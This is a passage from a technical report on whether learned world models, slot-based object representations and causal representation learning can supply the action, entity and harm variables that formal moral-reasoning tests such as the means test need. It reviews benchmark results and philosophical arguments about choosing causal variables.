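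The actions in these experiments are clicks on an image, motor angles and joint commands. In CausalWorld, Do-JEPA's two futures differ in a command made up of nine numbers, one for each joint. Moral rules apply to acts such as pushing someone, breaking a promise or giving a drug, none of which corresponds to a fixed command. Whether an arm movement pushes someone depends on whether a person is standing in front of the robot. A robot can also push the same person with either arm or by driving into them, and the commands would have little in common.

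BISCUIT's switches come closer to what a moral rule needs. Each switch depends on the scene as well as the command, so the one for the cube is roughly a variable for "the robot is touching the cube", whichever finger it uses. But a switch with two settings can show only whether there is contact, not what kind. It would be on whether the robot shoved a person onto the track or pulled them off it.

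The commands also do not mark where an act begins and ends. A push takes many commands, and a program could describe the same sequence as moving an arm, pushing a person or stopping a trolley with a person's body. The means test depends on which description the program uses. If the act is moving an arm, the program can keep the act, remove the hit and find that the five die. If the act is stopping a trolley with someone's body, the hit is part of the act, so the program cannot remove the hit and keep the act. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's reasoner also cannot check whether a rule forbids a joint command until someone describes what the robot is doing with it.

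## Can learned objects stand for the people and things an action affects?

Moral rules concern people and things as well as the agent's movements, because a harm happens to somebody, and a means is often a person or thing the agent uses. The formal accounts also need these entities. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's means test works by deleting them, and the verdict on Louis depends on how many people his model contains.

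When a model encodes a whole scene as a single vector of 192 numbers, no separate part of the vector represents an entity that could be deleted. Object-centric learning tries to provide such parts by encoding the scene as several vectors, called slots, one for each object.

### How slots divide up an image

The usual method is slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020). It works as follows:

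1. A neural network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each small patch.
2. A fixed number of slots start with random values.
3. The program scores how well each slot matches each patch. It turns the scores for a patch into shares that add up to 1 across the slots, so one slot can gain a larger share only if another loses some.
4. Each slot moves towards the average of the patches, weighted by its shares.
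5. The program repeats the last two steps a few times. A decoder then reconstructs the image from the slots, and the reconstruction error trains the whole system.

In a simple example, half the patches show a trolley and have the features (2, 0), and the other half show a worker and have the features (0, 2). Slot 1 starts at (1, 0) and slot 2 at (0.5, 0.5). To keep the arithmetic simple, each slot takes the value of its weighted average. In the first round, slot 1 gets 73% of each trolley patch and 27% of each worker patch, so it moves to (1.46, 0.54). Its share of the trolley patches rises to 86% in the second round and 95% in the third, and slot 2's share of the worker patches rises by the same amounts. The starting values are random because two slots that started with the same values would stay identical.

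The slots start from random values, so their numbering is arbitrary. The worker might be in slot 2 in one frame and slot 1 in the next, and a program that missed the swap would confuse the worker with the trolley. Video versions such as SAVi start each frame's slots from those of the previous frame. This helps, but *Causal-JEPA* still has to match slots when it compares a predicted scene with a goal, because their order can change.

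Early slot methods also did badly on real photographs. In *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022) trained the slots to reconstruct features from a large pretrained image network instead of pixels. As far as they knew, theirs was the first fully unsupervised object-centric model to succeed on unconstrained real-world images. VideoSAUR applies the same idea to video.

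### When slots must match objects

Good reconstruction does not guarantee that each slot holds one object, for the same reason that good images do not guarantee the right latent variables. Two results from 2023 give conditions that guarantee one object per slot.

In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues assume that each pixel depends on at most one object, and that no object divides into parts that carry unrelated information. If a learner reconstructs the images perfectly and its decoder uses at most one slot per pixel, then each slot contains all the information about one object and none about the others, a result called block identifiability. To measure how far a decoder violates the one-slot-per-pixel condition, they multiply each pixel's sensitivities to every pair of slots and add up the products. With two slots, a pixel with sensitivities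 of 3 and 2 adds 6 to the total, and a pixel with sensitivities of 3 and 0 adds nothing.

Under the second assumption, things that vary together form one object. A driver who always moves with the trolley might therefore count as part of the trolley, and a moral reasoner would fail to count the driver as a person.

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, assume instead that the image is a sum of separate images, one for each block of latent variables. Together with some technical conditions, this assumption also identifies the blocks. It can also allow the decoder to draw combinations that never occurred in training, such as a trolley on the side track beside an unharmed worker. Neither result requires the objects to be statistically independent, which suits scenes where the path of one object determines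 what happens to another.

Occlusion violates the assumptions that objects' contributions to an image add up and that each pixel depends on only one object. Suppose a trolley with a brightness of 0.6 partly hides a worker with a brightness of 0.3. Adding the two would give the overlapping pixels a brightness of 0.9, but the camera records 0.6. The colour of a pixel along the trolley's edge also depends on both objects, because a small movement of the trolley uncovers the worker. Shadows and reflections cause similar problems.

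Practical systems handle overlapping objects in a way that these guarantees do not cover. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2025) uses a decoder that draws an image and a mask for each slot, and the masks divide each pixel among the slots. This lets one object hide another, but it also makes each pixel depend on all the slots.

### From objects to their properties

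Even a perfect slot is too coarse for the means test. In the earlier example of the drug that causes a rash and then cures an infection, a sound test has to remove the rash but keep the patient, and a single slot represents both.

In *Object-Centric Architectures Enable Efficient Causal Representation Learning* (2023), Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues link objects to causal variables by separating the properties within each slot. They first point out that identical objects violate a common assumption of ordinary causal representation learning, that different latent states produce different images. If two identical workers stand at positions 3 and 8, swapping them produces the same image, so no encoder can tell which one is "worker 1".

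One method represents each object in a separate slot and learns from pairs of images between which only a few properties change. Since the same network encodes every slot, what it learns about the position of one object also applies to the others. Five objects with four properties each have 20 variables, but in principle the method needs examples of changes in only the four properties. It separated the properties in simple artificial images. It still depends on finding the objects correctly and on data in which properties change nearly one at a time, which are again hard to get for injuries.

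### Hiding an object so that the others reveal it

A world model with good slots can still ignore how objects affect one another. A rolling ball usually keeps rolling, so a model can predict most frames from each object's own past and pay little attention to collisions. *Causal-JEPA* (February 2026) tries to remove this shortcut during training:

1. A pretrained encoder, which no longer changes, turns each frame into slots.
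2. The program picks some objects at random and hides their slots throughout the recent history. It leaves only the earliest frame, so that the model knows which objects are missing.
3. A predictor uses the other slots, and the agent's actions if there are any, to fill in the hidden history and predict the future.
4. Training penalizes the squared distance between the predicted slots and the encoder's slots.

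If the program hides one ball during training and another ball swerves, the model can infer that the hidden ball probably hit it. After training, the model receives every object's history.

The main test used CLEVRER, a set of artificial videos of colliding objects with questions about them. Its counterfactual questions are about what would have happened without one of the objects. The table shows the percentage of these questions that the system answered correctly with each of two seven-slot encoders.

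| Objects hidden in training | VideoSAUR encoder | SAVi encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.7 | 41.1 |
| 1 | 49.7 | 43.1 |
| 2 | 50.3 | 60.2 |
| 3 | 63.6 | 43.8 |
| 4 | 68.8 | 34.1 |

Hiding objects can improve accuracy, but the best number to hide depends on the encoder. With SAVi, hiding four objects was worse than hiding none. The gain was larger on counterfactual questions than overall. With VideoSAUR, hiding objects raised accuracy over all questions from 82.8% to 89.4%. With SAVi, Causal-JEPA scored at best 60.2% on counterfactual questions, compared with 56.1% and 47.3% for two earlier object-based models.

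The gain on CLEVRER did not require hiding whole objects. The score was 68.9% when the program hid about the same share of the data by choosing random slots at single moments, and 69.8% when it hid continuous stretches.

The way the system answers also limits what the scores show. Causal-JEPA extends the actual video by 32 frames instead of simulating the scene with the object removed. A separate network, trained on questions with known answers, then reads the resulting slots and picks an answer. So the slots contain information that is useful for counterfactual questions. But Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test would require deleting a slot, running the model forward and getting the right future, and the experiment does not test whether this is possible.

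### Faster planning on Push-T

*Causal-JEPA* also reports results on Push-T, the block-pushing task from the previous section. A planner tested action sequences in the learned model and chose the ones that brought the predicted scene closest to the goal.

| World model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Image patches, without slots | 91.3% |
| Slots, with the same kind of predictor | 60.7% |
| Slots, with the new predictor but nothing hidden | 76.0% |
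| Slots, with one object hidden in training | 88.7% |

Dividing the scene into objects made planning much worse at first, but the new training method recovered most of the loss. The advantage of slots here is speed. The final model uses 768 numbers where the patch model uses 75,264, and it planned and carried out 50 trials in 673 seconds, compared with 5,763 for the patch model. That speed could help a moral reasoner, which has to predict the results of every alternative and then repeat the prediction with each harm removed.

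On this task, what the program hid did affect the success rate. Hiding a quarter of the data in continuous stretches reduced the rate to 55.3%, and hiding half reduced it to 5.3%.

### Does hiding an object count as an intervention?

*Causal-JEPA* calls hiding an object a "latent intervention on predictor observability" and states that this leaves the process behind the data unchanged. It uses "causal" to mean predictive links from past to future that remain stable when objects are hidden, "rather than claims of causal identifiability".

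Resani and Shi criticise the approach because the correct answers in training still come from the same recordings. If something irrelevant usually accompanies an outcome in those recordings, the model can rely on it and fail when one occurs without the other.

The switch case from the beginning of the report shows the difference. With the probabilities used there, the worker dies in 40% of cases. Suppose the camera shows the five people but neither the switch nor the trolley, and training hides the worker. The worker certainly survived if the five died, and died with probability 73% if they lived, so a good predictor will use the fate of the five to fill in the worker's. But if someone intervened to make the five safe whatever the trolley did, the worker's risk would still be 40%.

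*Causal-JEPA* calls the information that such a predictor uses an object's "influence neighborhood", defined as a smallest set of visible variables that predicts the hidden object as well as all the visible variables do. The paper proves that a predictor that ignores this set cannot reach the lowest possible error. It also warns that the set may include effects of the hidden object, or variables that only share an unseen cause with it, as the five and the worker share one here.

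The two papers differ little on the facts, and their dispute is mostly about whether "intervention" is a suitable word. The word can still mislead readers. Kim lists Causal-JEPA among models with "intervention-sensitive structural variables", a stronger description than the Causal-JEPA paper itself gives. The means test needs an intervention in the stricter sense, and guessing a harm that the camera did not record is a different task.

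### Objects in planning and reinforcement learning

Two recent systems use slots to choose actions and give each object a "causality score" between 0 and 1. In Nishimoto and Matsubara's system, a network learns these scores while it learns to earn rewards. The scores change how much attention the agent pays to each object. If the agent would otherwise attend equally to a goal with a score of 0.9 and a bystander with a score of 0.1, multiplying by the scores and rescaling gives the goal 90% of the attention and the bystander 10%.

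The system was tested on eight tasks from Safety Gym, in which a simulated robot reaches goals or presses buttons among obstacles. Its average reward was 12.4, against 10.2 for the best competitor, DreamerV3. When parts of the system were removed on two of the tasks, the slot-based world model alone improved results only marginally, while the scores improved them substantially, so much of the benefit seems to come from learning what to ignore.

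Succeeding this way is worrying if the objects include people. Someone the robot hurts as a side effect may not affect its reward, in which case nothing in training would raise that person's score. In the visualizations, the network that estimates future reward attended only to the goal object. Safety Gym also records costs for unsafe behaviour, but Nishimoto and Matsubara left them out because safety was not their aim. They also explain that "causality" in their title means dependency between parts of the network's input and is unrelated to causal inference.

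*Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scores in COMET, which plans by searching a tree of possible actions. It too describes the scores as learned relevance weights, not identified causal effects. COMET combines the action with each slot separately, so it can represent what an action does to each object. Compressing everything into a single action vector worked poorly.

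Across eight tasks, COMET scored higher on average than its competitors early in training, though results varied by task. It did only moderately well at lifting a block and pushing a cube, and Vakhitov and colleagues suspect this was because the encoder sometimes merged the cube with the background. If the encoder merged a person with the background, a moral reasoner would have no node for the victim. COMET also had no clear advantage when the agent had to reach its goal by pushing another object, a causal chain like using a person's body to stop a trolley. Vakhitov and colleagues explain that such goals involve longer causal chains than their attention mechanism captures.

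### Have segmentation models already solved the problem?

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that slots may no longer be needed to find objects, because pretrained segmentation models can "largely" solve the task of dividing a scene into objects. These models, which outline the objects in an image, beat slot methods by large margins on two artificial datasets, even though they had not been trained on the test images.

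Supervised segmentation models need annotated data, as Vakhitov and colleagues note, so they may not satisfy researchers who want to know how objects can emerge without supervision. For moral reasoning, however, a network trained on human annotations is the better choice if it outlines people more reliably. Some object-based world models already rely on masks of this kind.

But an outline is only a set of pixels. It does not separate a person's position from their health or predict where the trolley will go, so a system must still learn properties and dynamics. Vakhitov and colleagues report that current unsupervised methods also struggle with cluttered real scenes, especially when objects hide one another or have unclear edges.

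### From a slot to a harm

When slots work as intended, each one represents an entity that persists over time and has properties such as position, shape and motion. Slots are therefore much better than an undivided vector for determining what a robot touched. The harm node in the trolley model, however, stands for an event, "the trolley hits the worker", which involves two entities, each with its own slot, and a moment in time.

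A programmer could define a hit as the distance between the two slots falling to zero. This definition makes hits easy to detect but doesn't specify how to remove one. In the switch case, the program could move the worker off the side track or put the trolley back on the main track. Both edits keep the distance above zero, but the second makes the hit look like a means, so the program needs another rule for choosing which object to move.

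"Injures" is harder to define than "hits" because a surgeon's knife and an attacker's may follow similar paths, and a poison can kill without visible contact. Some harms don't correspond to any object. In Lindner and colleagues' care-robot example, the harm is a false belief, which no slot would contain.

Slots also do not distinguish people from things. The tests above used cubes, cylinders, buttons and game monsters, and a slot for a worker could be much the same as one for a mannequin. This may be the easiest problem to fix, since a classifier trained on labelled pictures can mark which slots represent people. Counting people is less certain because the number of slots is fixed in advance. If five people standing close together end up in one slot, the program would count them as one person when comparing deaths with rescues.

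## How well do current methods recover variables that are known?

Researchers can check whether a method has recovered the right variables only if they already know what those variables are. Most therefore test on simulated data, often generated to fit their own assumptions. As recently as September 2026, *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) relied on synthetic data built to satisfy its theorems. Such a test can show that a theorem works in practice, but it gives little idea of how a method would perform on images from an ordinary camera. Two benchmarks from 2025 are more independent, because their creators did not design them to suit one method.

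### A light tunnel with five inputs

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge tested methods on a real device, a long box with red, green and blue lights at one end, two rotating polarizing filters, several light sensors and a camera. A computer sets the brightness of each colour and the angle of each filter. A method succeeds if it recovers these five numbers from the images.

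The scene is much simpler than a kitchen or a street, but the filter angles are slightly hard to recover because the amount of light that gets through depends on the difference between them. Angles of 10 and 40 degrees dim the light exactly as much as angles of 50 and 80. To tell these settings apart, a learner has to use a faint halo of light reflected off the filters' frames. A small network trained on the correct answers predicted the five inputs from new images with an R² of 0.976, so the images do contain the information needed.

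The camera images also contain noise that most simulations leave out. The lights flicker about 2,000 times a second and the sensors add noise, so the same inputs don't always give the same image. The amount of noise depends on the filter angles. Many theorems, however, assume that the latent variables determine the image exactly.

To see how much this matters, Gamella and colleagues also trained a neural network to produce noise-free images from the same five inputs, so that they could run each method on both real and simulated images. They chose input values that fit each method's assumptions about the latent variables, so any remaining violation of its assumptions would come mainly from the real imaging process.

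### What three methods recovered

They tested one method from each of three families. The contrastive method, by Buchholz and colleagues, received 10,000 images without interventions and 10,000 for an intervention on each input. CITRIS received a sequence of images with its usual intervention labels. The table shows average scores over five training runs.

| Method and score | Real images | Simulated images |
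|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, MCC (higher is better) | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive, structural Hamming distance (lower is better) | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS, average R² for matching variables (higher is better) | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS, highest R² for mismatched variables (lower is better) | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method did fairly well on simulated images and failed on real ones. In this test, the learned graph always had as many arrows as the true one, and a reversed arrow counted as two errors, so a distance of 2 means one wrong arrow and 7.6 means nearly four. The five runs on real images also produced very different graphs. Changing the training settings made little difference, and the average recovery score never rose above 0.36 in a search over 54 combinations.

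CITRIS failed on both sets of images. The numbers it assigned to one input often predicted another input better than the one they were assigned to. Gamella and colleagues tried training it for twice as long and fixing which learned numbers belonged to which input, but neither helped. They left out one step that Lippe and colleagues had used to choose the best version of the model, because that step requires the true values of the variables. Leaving it out seems fair, since a robot would not have those values.

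The multiview method had a mixed result. It compares two sets of measurements and should recover the inputs that affect both. It should recover the three colours from images paired with readings of the light and the electric current, and it did so fairly well. In one set of runs, R² was 0.81 for red, 0.70 for green and 0.88 for blue.

In the same set of runs, the images were paired with a sensor that measured the angle of one filter. The method should have recovered that angle, and the sensor reading was almost a copy of it, but R² was only about 0.38 for each angle. The part of the system that processed the sensor reading learned the angle, but the part that processed the images did not. The same image network reached an R² of 0.993 when it was trained with the correct answers, so it was capable of recovering the angles, but the original training method did not lead it to do so.

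These R² values can also overstate how well a method recovered a variable. In the runs that paired images with light and current readings, the learned numbers predicted the second filter's angle with an R² of 0.64, although those readings do not depend on that angle. The inputs were correlated, so a representation of the colours alone could still partly predict the angles.

### A correction and some limits

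Gamella and colleagues revised their paper after discussions with Francesco Locatello, who co-developed the multiview method, and others. They made it clearer that different inputs do produce different images, corrected a statement about R², and weakened the claims in the abstract. The original abstract said that all the methods failed to recover the inputs of a system "where these methods are expected to work". The revised one says that the methods fail to consistently recover the inputs of a system that satisfies the field's "basic problem setup". The new wording is more accurate because the multiview method did recover the colours.

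A computer chose the values of the tunnel's inputs and the relations between them, so the test shows only whether a method can undo the imaging process, not whether assumptions about real causal relations are realistic. Also, according to Gamella and colleagues, only failure is informative, because a method that fails on such a simple device will probably fail in more complicated settings, but one that succeeds might still fail there.

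Later work has used the tunnel for other purposes. *CIDER-FM* (2026) predicts a light sensor's reading from colour settings that it receives as input. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) trains simple predictors on features that CLIP, an existing image network, extracts from the tunnel's images. Neither study was designed to discover the inputs without labels, and no later method appears to have done so on the real images.

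### More realistic scenes, but simulated ones

In *CausalVerse*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) built 24 simulated scenes with known variables. The scenes include people in rooms, falling and colliding objects, robots at work, and traffic. The number of variables per scene ranges from three to more than a hundred.

The main comparison used three kinds of image: a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and light bending as it passes through a material. The table gives the average for each method.

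| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the correct answers | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Uses differences between environments | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Prefers sparse mechanisms | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Scores were lower on video. Chen and colleagues tried five methods, including the iVAE, on a scene of falling objects and one of a robot. The best MCC was about 0.25 in both scenes, and R² ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, so these methods lost part of the information. Chen and colleagues suspect the falling objects were too small in the picture for the methods to follow well. The video results include no network trained on the correct answers, so they don't show how much better any system could have done.

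### How R² can be high when MCC is low

The contrastive method's MCC of 0.43 is compatible with its R² of 0.97. The rotated speed and distance also had a lower MCC (0.71) than R² (1), and the gap between the two scores can be wider with more variables.

Suppose a scene has four independent variables with equal variance, and a learner returns these four combinations:

- (Z₁ + Z₂ + Z₃ + Z₄)/2
- (Z₁ + Z₂ − Z₃ − Z₄)/2
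- (Z₁ − Z₂ + Z₃ − Z₄)/2
- (Z₁ − Z₂ − Z₃ + Z₄)/2

Adding and subtracting the combinations recovers every original variable exactly, so R² is 1. But each combination correlates with each variable at only 0.5 in absolute value, so MCC is 0.5. With 16 variables mixed in the same way, MCC falls to 0.25 while R² stays at 1. The gap between the two scores is therefore what one would expect from a learner that keeps nearly all the information about the variables but does little to separate them.

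MCC can also be too strict. If a variable follows the standard normal distribution and the learner returns its cube, the correlation is only 0.77, even though the learner has separated the variable perfectly, which is a success by the standard of most theorems. Some of the low scores may come from curved relationships like this one. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) reports both scores, which helps but does not distinguish a curved relationship from a mixture of variables.

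The means test needs separate variables, so MCC is more relevant to it than R². A system with an R² of 0.97 might describe a scene almost completely and still give the wrong verdict.

### What happens when the assumptions hold

Chen and colleagues deliberately left the methods' assumptions unmet, because a user often cannot tell whether they hold. The method that uses differences between environments needs at least 2n + 1 environments if n variables change between them. The data had four, which is enough only if a single variable changes. The sparsity method requires sparse causal graphs, but nothing made them sparse. The multiview and contrastive methods are guaranteed only to recover blocks of variables, so their low MCC scores do not contradict their theory.

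Chen and colleagues generated 40,040 new images of the spring, with enough environments for the method that relies on them. That method's MCC clearly improved, which is good evidence that at least part of the problem lies in the assumptions.

When the method was given wrong environment labels for pictures of people in rooms, its R² fell to −6.77, meaning its predictions were far worse than always guessing the average. A robot would have to work out for itself when its environment had changed, so it could often get these labels wrong.

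### Scores that are hard to reproduce

A score is useful only if other researchers can reproduce it. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed (2026), in *Causal Representation Learning on High-Dimensional Data*, checked CausalVAE, a well-known model that arranges its latent variables in a causal graph. They ran the published code ten times on simulated pictures of a pendulum and its shadow, and on pictures of water flowing from a container. The score, called MIC, measures how closely each learned variable follows its true counterpart, even if the relation is curved, and has a maximum of 100.

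| Pictures | Published MIC | Average of ten new runs | Average of the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 95.1 | 69.1 | 81.2 |
| Water flow | 72.1 | 57.3 | 74.1 |

The better half of the water runs matched the published score, but even the better half of the pendulum runs fell well short of theirs. The ten pendulum scores had a standard deviation of 21.7, compared with 2.4 in the original paper. The published code did not cover CausalVAE's tests on photographs of faces. Tests of other models used different selections of those photographs, from 20,000 to more than 200,000, so their scores are hard to compare.

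The graph treated as correct is sometimes doubtful too. In one popular version of the face data, it contains an arrow from a person's gender to whether their eyes are open. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed point out that nothing in biology or behaviour justifies this arrow, so a method that recovered the graph perfectly would reproduce an error.

Which model ranks best can also depend on the score used. On the pendulum pictures, CausalVAE had by far the best MIC of the three models that Sadeghi and Abd Almageed compared, but it was the worst at reconstructing the images. Scores also depend heavily on how learned variables are matched to true ones. For a beta-VAE trained on the water pictures, MIC ranged from 13 to 67 across different pairings.

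The paper proposes combining eight scores into one, based on the area of a diagram with one axis per score. The two ordinary models then get 0.590 and 0.586, and CausalVAE gets 0.534. However, the formula makes the area proportional to the sum of the eight scores, so the combined score, after rescaling, is their average. The paper compares a model that fails in one respect to a car with a flat tyre, but an average can hide such a failure.

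Sadeghi and Abd Almageed note that most scores for counterfactual images measure how realistic the images look, not whether they show the right outcome. With simulated data, researchers can check the outcome by making the same change in the simulator and comparing its result with the counterfactual image. This test would be useful for a program that has to decide whether five people would have survived.

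Other researchers also doubt the usual scores. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) reports that every score it examined, including MCC and R², fails in at least one common setting. *The third pillar of causal analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a replacement that measures how well a representation fits its intended causal task. It is too early to tell whether others will adopt it.

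### Why do the methods fail?

The results so far suggest several explanations, and no single one fits all the failures.

Camera noise is a plausible reason why the contrastive method failed on real images of the tunnel after working on noise-free simulated ones. Gamella and colleagues suggest that noise obscures the small changes in the latent variables that the method has to detect. But their simulator also smooths away some of the fine detail in the halo, so the two sets of images differ in more than noise. Noise cannot be the main cause of failure for CITRIS and the multiview method, because they did about equally badly without it. MCC was also low on *CausalVerse*, whose scenes have no sensor noise.

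The assumptions matter, as the extra environments for the spring show, but they don't fully explain the results. When Sadeghi and Abd Almageed ran the same code ten times on the same kind of data, the scores varied enormously even though the assumptions were equally true or false each time. That variation must come from training. The image network in the tunnel experiment could have learned to read the filter angles but didn't, which also suggests that training failed.

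A training method usually combines a task, such as reconstructing an image or filling in a hidden piece of it, with a constraint from causal theory. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, tried different combinations of tasks and constraints on *CausalVerse* and found that the effect of a constraint depends strongly on the task. They argue that researchers have paid too little attention to the choice of task. If this is right, changing the task might improve some methods without any new theory.

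Gamella and colleagues think CITRIS and the multiview method probably failed because of both unsuitable assumptions and poor training, and they cannot rule out that another network or more data would have helped. A simple bug is unlikely, because they first reproduced the original synthetic experiments and asked the developers for advice. Still, when a method fails on both real and simulated images, we learn little about what is special about real ones.

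Defenders of these methods can reply that these are early tests and that the methods often ran outside their stated conditions. This reply is strong for the main *CausalVerse* results, where the conditions were deliberately violated, but weaker for the tunnel, where Gamella and colleagues arranged the inputs to suit each method and only the imaging process was outside their control. A robot's camera would also be noisy, and its surroundings would not be arranged to suit the method. The theorems may well be correct, but a user needs to know that a method's conditions hold, and checking them may require knowing the very variables the method is supposed to find.

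Comparing runs can reveal some failures even when the true causal graph is unknown. When the contrastive method failed on real images, its five runs produced different graphs. Agreement between runs would be only weak evidence of success, however, because CITRIS did badly in all five of its runs.

### No variable for harm

None of these tests includes a harm as a variable to recover. The tunnel's inputs are brightness levels and angles, which a computer can set to any value thousands of times. Researchers studying injuries do not have this control over their variables.

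The traffic scenes in *CausalVerse* come closest to the actions and effects that matter in moral reasoning. Changing the speed of one car can cause an accident, and the simulator records variables such as vehicle positions and the weather. But the main comparisons used the physics, robot and indoor scenes, so they don't measure whether a method can isolate a collision. Even a collision variable would not indicate whether anybody was hurt.

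The best scores in both benchmarks came from networks trained on correct answers. If people can label examples of a collision or a fall, supervised training is likely to detect these events more reliably than any of the methods above. Still, the supervised network in *CausalVerse* averaged an MCC of only 0.89 on the pictures of people in rooms. Supervised training also does not learn the equations that the means test needs.

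## Who decides which variables are the right ones?

Benchmarks compare learned variables with those built into a simulator or laboratory device, and identifiability theorems compare them with the latent variables assumed to have produced the data. Both presuppose one true set of variables for the learner to find. Many writers on causation think instead that a scene has many correct causal descriptions, and that the best one depends on its intended use. If so, a learner could meet either standard and still return the wrong variables for moral reasoning.

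### Two correct descriptions of one stereo

Some amplifiers have a volume knob for the left speaker (L) and another for the right (R). Others have a knob for overall volume (V) and one for balance (B), with L = V + B and R = V − B. All four quantities make good causal variables. Raising V alone by 1 raises both L and R by 1, and raising L alone by 1 raises V and B by 0.5 each.

Suppose a method that relies on single-variable interventions is given recordings made while someone turned one knob at a time. It should return L and R for the first amplifier, but V and B for the second. Apart from scale and sign, each pair is a 45-degree rotation of the other, like the speed and distance in the earlier example. The "true" variables are therefore the ones that the interventions in the data happen to target. For a robot learning from its own movements, these are the variables its motors can change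 separately, which may not include any harm or benefit.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, argue that the choice of variables is partly subjective, because "Nature does not provide a uniquely correct set of variables." Once the variables are chosen, the world determines which equations correctly predict the effects of interventions. After a traffic accident, an engineer might blame the road design and a sociologist the pub near the highway, and a causal model can support either answer, depending on its variables. *Causes and Explanations*, the source of their definition of actual causation, also says that the choice of variables depends partly on the model's purpose.

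This does not make every choice equally good. Halpern and Hitchcock want a lawyer to be able to defend a causal model in court and an opponent to be able to attack it, and they give several grounds for attack:

- The model is too small. In another version of the rock-throwing example, Billy throws too, but Suzy's rock arrives first. With variables only for the two throws and the broken bottle, both throws count as causes. Adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle leaves only Suzy's. If further variables never change the verdict again, that is a good reason to accept the model.
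- Two variables are logically related. Nobody can say "hello" loudly without saying "hello", so no intervention can set the first to 1 and the second to 0. "Injured" and "has a broken leg" have the same problem.
- One variable combines outcomes that do not exclude each other. A variable that is 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does has no value for both or neither.

A learner would make the last mistake if it merged the trolley's possible victims into one variable for "who dies", which has no value for the outcome where everyone survives.

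Such criticisms narrow the choice of variables but don't settle it. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) points out that even a simple story in which Suzy's rock hits first can be modelled with more than one set of variables, and accepts that good modelling is still more an art than a science. Philosophers also disagree about whether causation itself depends on which variables are chosen. According to *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022), James Woodward, who developed the interventionist theory of causation, first defined causation relative to a set of variables and later removed this relativity from his most general notion of a cause.

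### The trouble with total cholesterol

Some variables are problematic because they can be set in more than one way. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines illustrate this with total cholesterol, which they treat as the sum of HDL and LDL. They give two examples with invented numbers. In the first, HDL protects against heart disease and LDL causes it. In the second, only the total affects heart disease.

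| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease, first example | Second example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% | 10% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% | 30% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% | 30% |
| High | High | High | 30% | 80% |

In the first example, a doctor who sets a patient's total cholesterol to "medium" might reduce the risk of heart disease to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on how the treatment works. Spirtes and Scheines call such an intervention ambiguous. Observation doesn't help much, because with the proportions of high HDL and LDL that they assume, 61% of people with a medium total have heart disease, which matches neither intervention. A randomized trial would give a single figure for whichever drug or diet it used, and would not show that another treatment with the same target could do the opposite. Something like this seems to have happened in real experiments.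 *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) describes diet experiments that reached opposite conclusions about total cholesterol, and attributes the conflict to treating the total as a single cause.

In the second example, setting total cholesterol has a definite effect on heart disease. But its effect on another illness in the same model is ambiguous, because that illness depends only on HDL and its risk could be either 20% or 90%. A variable can therefore suit one effect but not another. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, argues that, in general, whether an intervention is well defined depends on the effect of interest, so the choice of variables is "a highly pragmatic issue".

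Data can sometimes show that a total is safe to use. In the second example, once we know the total, knowing HDL or LDL doesn't help us predict heart disease any better. This shows up in other measurements, such as the illness that depends on HDL, so a suitable procedure can detect it even if nobody has measured HDL or LDL. But the pattern holds only because the two medium rows have exactly the same risk, and the usual faithfulness assumption rules out such coincidences. Spirtes and Scheines had to relax that assumption, and they had no general procedure. *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2021) proposes a way to detect badly defined variables from the independent components of the data, which is related to the methods described earlier in this report.

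### Injury has the same fault

"Injury" groups together events with different consequences, though it seems a natural harm variable. In the push case, let J be 1 if the person on the bridge is injured, either by the trolley or by falling on the stairs. Setting J to 0 is unambiguous because it means neither event happens. If we do this but keep the push, the five die, so the means test gives the right answer.

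Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test of intention requires J to be 1 without the push, which can happen in two ways. If the trolley hits the person anyway, the outcome is worth 4, as before, and the bystander counts as having intended the injury. If the person falls on the stairs, the outcome is worth −1 and the bystander counts as not having intended it. J does not determine which calculation to use. Philosophers have a related dispute about how narrowly one may describe what an agent intends.

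One might avoid the difficulty by counting only treatments as causes, meaning things an experimenter could apply to a subject, such as drugs and diets. Dong attributes this view to the statistician Paul Holland. A robot's own actions would qualify, but an injury would not, because it is a condition of the person, more like obesity than a drug. The means test treats the harm as a possible cause of the good, so many of its questions would be badly formed on Holland's view. Dong is more liberal and holds that a hypothetical intervention can be enough if its effect is sufficiently definite. This allows the means test as long as someone defines the harm narrowly enough.

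### When a coarse model agrees with a detailed one

The theory of causal abstraction gives a precise test of whether a coarse variable is safe to use. Suppose two crates stand on a platform that gives way above 100 kilograms. A detailed model has a variable for each crate's weight, and a coarse one has only the total. The test uses two translations:

- The state map turns a detailed state into a coarse one. Weights of 40 and 70 become a total of 110.
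- The intervention map does the same for interventions. "Set the weights to 40 and 70" becomes "set the total to 110".

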